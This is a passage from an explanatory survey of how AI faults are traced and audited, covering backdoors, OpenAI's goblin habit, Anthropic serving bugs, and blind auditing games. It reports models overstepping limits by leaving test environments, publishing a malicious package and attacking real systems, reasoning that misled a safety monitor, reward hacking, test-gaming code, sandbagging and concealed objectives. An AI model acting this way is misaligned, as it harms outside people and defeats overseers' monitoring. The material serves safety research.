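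Understanding a network could help more against the first kind of backdoor, which can't be detected from the model's answers alone. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide its mechanism from someone reading the weights. A person who understood the network might detect and locate the fault by noticing the extra machinery, and then reject the model. But she still couldn't find an input that activates the backdoor, because no efficient procedure can do so even with the weights. Microsoft's scanner does find triggers, but it doesn't locate the fault.

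Most backdoors probably lack this kind of cryptographic protection. ARC doubts that ordinary training would ever produce anything so precise, but notes that ordinary networks are already obscure to people in a looser sense. Better interpretability could reduce that obscurity. Christiano and colleagues hope for "mechanistic" defences, which examine how a function computes its answer, as the defence for decision trees does.

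Such defences may need more understanding in harder cases. Checking whether any part of a logical formula receives an unusual pattern of inputs can miss a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues describe a formula that gives a wrong answer on exactly one input, even though each of its parts receives every possible pattern at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in a simpler, equivalent form makes the exception obvious. Having to reorganise the computation in this way is closer to reverse engineering than to counting questions, though the defender still doesn't have to explain what the formula is for.

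Information from outside the network could help more than a better reading of the weights. Christiano and colleagues note that, in the construction behind their result on circuits, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger. ARC suggests that a developer who has watched the whole training process might have a similar advantage. The railway has no record of the training process for a model it downloaded. It could ask the supplier for the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues' second theorem shows that the data may not be enough and that the railway would also have to check where the random numbers used in training came from.

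## Tracing strange or degraded behaviour to its cause

When a company's own model starts behaving oddly, investigators have no planted fault to check their diagnosis against. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published several investigations of such cases. The investigators mostly compared records, rolled back changes and experimented with inputs, and seldom needed to look inside the network.

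### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins more often, and no test flagged it. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was alarmed until GPT-5.4, when users and employees noticed a bigger increase.

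This time the investigators split ChatGPT's traffic by the personality each user had chosen. One option, called Nerdy, came with an instruction to be playful and to avoid taking itself too seriously. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio between the two rates is:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) = 26.68 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

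The Nerdy personality used the word "goblin" about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Software engineers locate bugs in a similar way, by comparing passing and failing runs. The comparison narrowed the search to one part of the product, but it didn't show whether the playful instruction was enough to make the model mention goblins or whether training might have taught it to. OpenAI suspected training, because goblins had become more common with successive releases.

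To check, the investigators used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to compare the scores that the model's answers had received during training. For the same task, they compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably playful in other ways too, so the reward may have been responding to the general tone, but it would have made goblins more common either way.

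That didn't explain why a third of the mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality, where this reward had never applied. The investigators tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy instruction. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions of goblins rose from 3 to 9 in every 100 Nerdy answers, they might rise from 4 to 12 in every 10,000 other answers. The habit had spread beyond the setting where training rewarded it.

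OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then made the habit worse. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which contained goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Developers reused some of the model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning, and the model learned the habit again from them, even without the reward. The investigators searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but frogs had not, since most mentions of them were relevant.

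OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction telling GPT-5.5 not to mention the creatures, which suppresses the behaviour without correcting what the model learned in training. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back.

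The company managed all four tasks without any account of the model's internals. Users and staff detected the habit, the traffic split located it in one part of the product, though not in the weights, the reward comparison identified a cause, and the changes to training should protect later models. The evidence is weakest for the cause, because OpenAI describes no experiment in which it trained the same model with and without the suspect reward. The case rests instead on several observations that fit together.

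### Three bugs in the serving software

Three bugs caused the decline in the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025, which had looked like a single fault. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that users' complaints at first seemed to reflect normal variation. All three bugs were in the software that runs the model, and the weights were undamaged.

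One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work between servers, which accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, the rest of the conversation was likely to go there too, so some people had a bad experience throughout while others noticed nothing.

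Another bug came from a faulty setting on one type of chip. The bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions and obvious errors in code. Claude Opus 4.6's later tendency to answer in Russian or Arabic would have looked much the same to users, but it came from the training data.

The last bug was in the step that picks the next token. To save time, the software used a shortcut to find the most probable tokens, but the shortcut returned the wrong ones for some combinations of settings. Engineers had met a related problem in December 2024 and worked around it. In August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding the deeper bug. This bug was especially hard to trace because whether it appeared depended on unrelated details,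 including whether debugging tools were running. De Kleer and Williams's assumption that measuring a circuit doesn't disturb it therefore didn't hold here.

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives several reasons why Anthropic's evaluations missed all this. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of a task may not change the final score. Scores also vary from run to run, which can hide a small drop. If the routing bug spoiled one in ten of the answers it touched, it would have lowered the average score by only 0.08 percentage points when it affected 0.8% of requests, and by only 1.6 points when it affected 16%. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the problem. Each bug also produced different symptoms at different rates across the three kinds of hardware Anthropic runs Claude on, so the reports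 didn't seem to describe any single fault.

Anthropic corrected the routing, withdrew the faulty setting and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug began, it reported in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that engineers had found the causes. Detecting and locating the bugs took nearly all of that time, and repairing them afterwards was ordinary software work.

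### A programming assistant that forgot its reasons

Anthropic investigated similar complaints in spring 2026, when Claude Code became forgetful and repetitive. Customers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code, had no trouble, so this time the company could quickly rule out the weights and the servers and conclude that the fault was in the product around the model.

It still took weeks to find, because three changes had reached different groups of users on different dates, and together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default for reasoning because in high mode the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and internal tests suggested that medium mode was only slightly less capable. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month.

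The bug that discarded earlier reasoning was harder to catch. Engineers had meant to clear that reasoning only once, to make it cheaper to resume an idle session. Instead the code kept clearing it, so the model lost its record of why it had chosen each step, and users hit their usage limits sooner. Human and automated reviewers had passed the code. Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce inside the company, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later tested whether two of its models could find the bug in the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found it when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

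The investigators tested the instruction limiting the length of replies with a form of ablation, removing lines from Claude Code's instructions one at a time and measuring the effect of each. Weeks of testing before release had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line four days after introducing it.

### When the weights themselves reason worse

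A model's reasoning can also decline because training or compression has damaged its weights. Two research groups caused such damage on purpose, so they had an undamaged model for comparison.

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave four language models further training on junk posts from the social network X, and trained comparison models on the same amount of better text. The models got worse as the share of junk in the mixture increased. Between 0% and 100% junk, the score on a set of science questions fell from 74.9 to 57.2, and the score on a test of handling long texts fell from 84.4 to 52.3. The researchers then read the models' written reasoning and found that most of the additional errors came from skipping steps or leaving out the reasoning altogether. Further training on instructions and clean text only partly restored the models' performance.

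Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer digits. This lets the model run on cheaper machines, but it can badly damage performance in mathematics. In *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) compared the compressed model's solutions with the original's, step by step, to find the first wrong step. Errors tended to start early and spread to the final answer. Compression increased mistakes in method and calculation more than misunderstandings of the problem. They then fine-tuned the compressed model on examples aimed at those first wrong steps. As few as 332 examples and a few minutes on one processor brought its mathematics back towards the original level.

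Both groups found the damage in the text of the reasoning but did not identify the weights responsible. A developer who compresses her own model can use the second method because she has the original for comparison. Damage from bad training data is harder to undo, and if the bad data was in the original training, there may be no undamaged version.

### Mythos 5 and the explanation that Anthropic withdrew

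In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, and found that Claude models had done something similar. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had given them access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public software repository and gained access to a real security company's database.

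Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything it encountered was part of the simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) took this largely at face value. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" and suggested that the models' mistake was arguably reasonable. On this diagnosis, the test environment was at fault, as the serving software had been the year before.

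In September, Anthropic revised its diagnosis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its new diagnosis is biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified the models' actions) and recklessness (a readiness to keep pursuing the task when doing so could cause harm).

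The same written reasoning would have misled Anthropic's monitor for reckless behaviour. When the company ran the monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged about 1% of the actions. With the reasoning removed, leaving only the model's actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

### Showing the model its evidence out of context

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs that it was on the real internet. The researchers showed each result the model had received during the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly identified only three results (1%) as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real.

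The fresh copies are a healthy reference with the same weights, so the difference must come from the context. But context can change a judgement for good reasons. The original model had been told it had no internet access, and the fresh copies had not seen the rest of the exercise. Researchers also asked the fresh copies directly whether the results looked real, while the original model could skip the question. The 79% shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but it doesn't by itself prove that the original model's reading was biased.

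The researchers next cut the transcript off at many points and asked the model at each one whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 had settled on its plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. By action 250, out of nearly 1,900, that figure had fallen to about 15%, and it later fell almost to zero. The model's instructions hadn't changed, and evidence that the internet was real had accumulated. Software condensed the long transcript into a summary twice, and after the second time the figure jumped back to about 40%.

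Factors unrelated to the evidence also influenced the answers. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of cases when asked openly and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases it took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

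### Editing the transcript and running it again

A model's answers to questions may have little to do with why it acts. The researchers tested possible causes by editing the transcript just before a decision, rerunning the model from that point many times, and counting how often it still took the action. They call this resampling, and it is similar to delta debugging.

| Change to the transcript | Result |
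|---|---|
| Added signs that the target was real, just before the model committed to its plan | The share of reasoning that said it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went outside its test environment about 45% of the time |
| Added one line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | The model never used its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
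| Reminded the model which systems were in scope, immediately before it acted | It stopped 90% of the time |
| Gave the same reminder one turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| Gave no reminder | 0% |

If the model had behaved this way because it mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the behaviour less common. The added signs of reality changed what the model wrote but hardly changed what it did, which is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. The outright statement did make the behaviour less common, so the behaviour depended at least partly on whether the model believed its targets were real.

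The reminders point to what Anthropic calls a momentum effect, in which a few turns of the model's own activity are enough to override an instruction it would otherwise obey. The researchers acknowledge that this effect could also influence resampling, because each run starts from a transcript already full of bad behaviour, and some of what follows may be the model continuing in the same style.

The method also separated faults that looked alike. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company and had written plainly in its reasoning that the company was real. When researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the model's rate of engagement with it barely changed, from 69% to 67%. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had wrongly assumed that it had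 permission, so clearer limits might have prevented its attack.

An unreleased research model showed a third pattern. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, reached the wrong conclusion, and eventually stopped when it recognised a real company's name. In July Anthropic had taken the decision to stop as a hopeful sign about its newest model. But when researchers reran the model from the moment of recognition, for up to ten more actions each time, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. If every further ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending in a stop, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If the chances were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. When the instructions allowed the model to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its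 original target.

### A second team finds the same gap

Mythos 5 also caused an incident in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In nine of 43 test runs, the model took actions that affected real people or organisations outside the exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious, it tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, so the model's mistake can't be explained by it being falsely told that it had none.

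In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that the model works from when a transcript becomes too long. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real human with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

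After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every run after all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A neuropsychologist would call this a dissociation, because the model could judge the action correctly and still perform it. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including some from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't test this without knowing more about the training.

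They also examined the quality of the model's arguments. For example, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. All 15 kinds supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness should also produce some bad arguments for the opposite conclusion, so this one-sidedness is better evidence of bias than the gap between 79% and 1%.

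### What the internals added

Anthropic also used two white-box tools on the Mythos 5 transcript. One measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, it detected activations associated with words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The other was a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. Anthropic applied it to 234 actions where the reasoning referred to a simulation. In 44 of them (19%), the descriptions indicated that something was real, though nothing in the surrounding text did.

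These results might mean that the model represented doubts it never wrote down, but they are small, and natural language autoencoders can invent details. The researchers found stable signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers to their questions in which the model had called its actions harmless. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" might reveal a hidden motive, or it might equally be a fair summary of the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing.

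The research model provided a better control. Its descriptions showed stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 answers where it said it wouldn't attack a real target but carried on anyway, and no reliable signal in answers where it chose to stop. Anthropic treats all the white-box evidence as weak, and its diagnosis would have been almost the same without it. It trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions more, which its researchers have more experience interpreting.

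### The search for a root cause

"Biased reasoning" describes what went wrong in the transcript but doesn't explain how Mythos 5 came to reason that way. Anthropic looked for the origin in training and did not find a single root cause.

During reinforcement learning, the training stage that uses rewards, a classifier found mild examples of Mythos 5 arguing its way around rules in 3.4% of episodes early on and 2.0% late on. This is evidence against the most obvious explanation, that reinforcement learning had rewarded such arguments, because they should then have become more common. The most common argument, found in 42% of the flagged episodes, was that the tests wouldn't check for a violation.

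Excuses about simulation were much rarer, appearing alongside reckless or dishonest acts in about 0.025% of episodes. They were concentrated in certain computer tasks that had no proper solution because of design mistakes. In one, the model needed a payment card, found a colleague's, and reasoned that using it was fine in a sandbox. The model was right that these tasks were simulated. Anthropic suggests that a model trained mostly in simulations may tend to conclude that it is in one whenever it is unsure. Mythos 5 made this excuse more often than most recent models did, but less often as its training went on, so the training rewards don't obviously explain it.

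The investigators did find a decision that probably made matters worse. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, with and without a few exercises designed to teach limits, such as an impossible task that rewards the model only for accepting failure. Staff found the version without the exercises more usable, it did only slightly worse on safety tests, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

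To measure their effect, researchers returned to a version of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a larger set of these exercises. They scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The saved version averaged about 5.2. The released Mythos 5, which had continued from the same point without the larger set, averaged about 4.1, and the new version averaged about 2.8. The goblin investigation lacked this kind of controlled comparison. The result is evidence that the exercises reduce biased reasoning, even though its cause remains unknown. Similarly, retraining GPT-4o on secure code reduced its misalignment without using the persona feature behind it.

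It is uncertain how well the repair works outside a simulation. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it recognised simulations too often for the results to be informative. Developers can learn less from re-creating an incident as models get better at recognising tests.

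Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff, and AISI is sharing its transcripts too. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's broader claims about misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the company's August risk report and did not investigate the incidents.

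## Which tools find a hidden fault in blind tests

Unlike the Mythos 5 investigation, blind tests on model organisms have a correct answer that the organisers know and the investigators don't. If investigators with a particular tool succeed more often than those without it, the tool probably helps.

### The 2025 auditing game

In March 2025 Anthropic published a test of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), using the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that puts chocolate into recipes. Its makers had trained it to have a hidden motive. The model learned 52 false beliefs about the errors reward models make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, from many fictional documents, including blog posts and academic papers.

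These documents taught the model about the errors but didn't make it exploit them. A second round of training reinforced it for exploiting 47 of the 52, and it then exploited the other five as well. The 52 behaviours have only one thing in common, which is that reward models supposedly rate them highly, so the model had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models rate highly. Its makers also trained it not to admit this.

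Four teams investigated the model, with different levels of access to it. Three had a sample of its training data and one had none. After an open-ended investigation, the organisers told every team about one of the odd behaviours and asked for its root cause and any other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with training data answered correctly, and the team without it failed.

The teams chatted with the model, made it begin an answer with the opening of an imaginary private notepad, and used an SAE to see which concepts were active. The SAE linked the odd behaviours to training text about reward models. But the breakthrough was finding the small set of fictional documents, because a team could then read the list of 52 errors or ask the model to recite it. Marks and colleagues warn that a real fault may not come from such documents, and advise against drawing strong conclusions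 from four teams.

Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's researchers repeated it with AI agents, which can start each game without knowing the answer. The agents succeeded when they had an SAE trained on the fictional documents, but failed when the SAE was trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAE worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating text.

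To avoid this, they trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder on general text only. Agents with the autoencoder could identify the root cause without any training data, because its descriptions often labelled an odd behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The SAE gave no reliable benefit. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

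This is a strong result for a white-box tool, but the researchers applied the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained another autoencoder at a later layer, its descriptions didn't mention reward models. An investigator facing an unfamiliar fault wouldn't know which layer to choose.

Agents given all the training data did worse than agents given only the earliest part, which contained the fictional documents. The agents seemed to assume the fault came from later training, so they mostly searched the later data when they had it.

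### AuditBench

Testing on one model with one fault can't show which tools work in general. AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training the models not to confess. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in most conversations, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, appear only in particular settings.

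Half the models learned their behaviour from 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated it. The other half learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at first, the models trained on conversations confessed to the behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51%.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite the confessions to remove the secret. In the milder form of training against confession, the models imitated the rewritten answers. The stricter form, KTO, also penalised the original confessions, and it reduced the confession rates to about 1% and 2%.

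The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had an extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 runs.

Three of the black-box tools take the model out of its usual role. In text completion, the agent gives the model plain text to continue, without chat formatting. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. Each tool also has a "scaffolded" version, in which another language model writes many varied inputs and the agent receives all the results together.

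| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, an SAE, an activation oracle and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into likely tokens. They helped only on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the milder training against confession. On those models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same milder training against confession.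 On models with KTO training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for models trained on conversations.

On the models that combined conversations with KTO, nine of the twelve extra tools lowered the agent's success rate compared with chat alone, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

Much of scaffolded text completion's lead came from the models trained on documents. With these models, it succeeded on 86.6% of runs after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after KTO. These models had learned their behaviour from plain text, so asking them to continue plain text may have brought some of it back. Investigators did best when they could recover something like the training data, as in the 2025 game and with Microsoft's backdoor scanner.

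White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with an SAE, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. For the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped, but scaffolded user sampling raised the number of successful runs to 14 or 15 out of 16. When the model wrote messages as a user, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on this clue.

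### Evidence that the agents didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without using the agent, whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three explanations for it.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helped by using the tools for the agent.

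Some tools distracted the agent with false leads. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued them. With Petri's conversations, which mostly tested for sabotage, the agent asked the suspect model about a third as many questions of its own. It identified the model with strong views on animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 when it had only chat. Petri did help the agent identify models that agree with users' mistakes, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17.

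The agent could also draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. When given an impossible programming problem, one model wrote code that returned the expected answers to the tests and presented it as a full solution. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent then asked the model general questions about puzzles and code, but never gave it an impossible problem.

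Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so a more capable agent might make better use of the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The results depend on both the tool and the investigator, so a better investigator could change the ranking of tools.

### When some of the suspects are healthy

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so an agent can't lose points for wrongly flagging a healthy one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, run by the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators, that included healthy models. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. This is a simple stand-in for sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. The other team had to say which models were underperforming.

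The healthy models had harmless oddities designed to arouse suspicion. The investigators could compare each suspect with a small model they knew to be healthy, but not with the other suspects. They spent 160 person-hours reading answers, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. In a second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how confident they were that each model was underperforming.

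| Model | What the first team had made | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks by imitating a smaller model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms only on hacking exercises, and overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Healthy, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Healthy, but sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Healthy small model, padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

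The investigators were right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, the investigators wrote that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The rules required at least 90% confidence to get credit for identifying a faulty model, which probably led them to exaggerate, but they were still wrong about which models to suspect.

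Yew was a copy of the healthy model the testers were using for comparison, with useless layers added to make it look bigger. They expected a bigger model to do better, so Yew's ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. Prompts meant to bring out hidden ability also misled them, because some healthy models improved more than Cedar did.

The probes had pointed to Cedar on many tasks, but they also responded to Baobab's double negatives. The investigators couldn't separate that effect from real deception, so with good reason they didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. The tool-to-agent gap therefore affects people too.

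In the second phase, the investigators fine-tuned Cedar on a single correct answer, and its scores rose sharply across several tasks, which revealed that it had been holding back. The same training would probably have exposed Oak, whose score on hacking exercises later rose by about 35 points, but the team ran out of time. The training also raised Baobab's score on hard science questions by 10 points, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

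Training on one correct answer repaired models more reliably than it revealed which ones were underperforming. For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers give every model this training before measuring its abilities, since they can do so without knowing which ones are underperforming. They caution that a model with a simple password may be easier to repair than one that underperforms for its own reasons.

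In an earlier trial round, the investigators identified one of two faulty models and didn't flag any healthy ones. Those faulty models had learned from answers written under instructions to do badly, whereas Cedar and Oak had learned to imitate a weaker model's mistakes. A model instructed to deceive its auditors can also mislead an audit.

### Tools that need no account of the internals

An SAE requires a list of a model's concepts, which someone has to label before an investigator can use the SAE. Fine-tuning a model on one correct answer requires no list or labels. If investigators mainly lacked prior knowledge of the model's internals, the tools that supply it should have an advantage in blind tests.

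*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 small models. Each had learned to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on up to four of ten listed facts. Some models had also learned to explain their real rule, some to explain a false one and some to give no explanation. For each model, an agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. The table shows how often the agent's predictions were right.

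| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's answer when prompted to explain | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise the best tool was relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact in the prompt affects the model's decision and doesn't need a list of concepts. Neither the SAE nor circuit tracing, which follows chains of learned features through the network, gave a reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that many of the weaker tools mainly revealed which facts were in the prompt, but an investigator needed to know which facts the model was using.

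Self-report also avoids cataloguing a model's concepts. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method of Goel and colleagues, which trains an adapter to describe what a fine-tune has changed, to a larger model and a much wider range of training examples, from backdoors to harmful role-play. On AuditBench, an agent with the new adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the paper's tests and 44% for the best white-box tool. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues reached 58% with scaffolded text completion. *WaXup* (2026) describes a later method for training self-reports, which improved on its baseline for every category of behaviour tested.

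The adapter was better at naming behaviours than at explaining them. In a copy of the model from the 2025 game, it revealed 16 of the 52 odd behaviours, compared with 2 when the researchers questioned the model without it, but it never revealed the aim behind them. It also did less well on faults that were already in the model before the adapter was trained, such as the railway's closed station. For two AuditBench behaviours, correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10% when the fault was already there.

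In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use training to check for a fault that an investigator already suspects. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but let only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has a hidden tendency towards the behaviour should pick it up more easily than one that has to learn it from scratch.

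Kane and colleagues tried the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with no planted fault. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that made the model claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With only 5% of the trainable weights free to change, the false claims about code reached 64% of their level with all the trainable weights free. The other two behaviours stayed at zero. An investigator can use the method without knowing which prompts trigger a behaviour, but she has to guess what the behaviour is. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

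### What a planted fault can show

In most of these tests, success means naming the fault. If an agent examines the railway's model and includes "gives last year's Sunday times" among its ten guesses, it succeeds under AuditBench's rules. The developer would still have to rule out nine wrong guesses, and she wouldn't know how to remove the fault or which file had caused it. In the 2025 game, teams also had to name a cause, but they didn't have to locate the fault in the network or repair it.

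Investigators in the 2025 game and AuditBench also knew that the model had a fault, and those in the sandbagging game knew what kind of fault to look for. A developer checking a new model doesn't know whether there is a fault to find, and may stop looking too soon.

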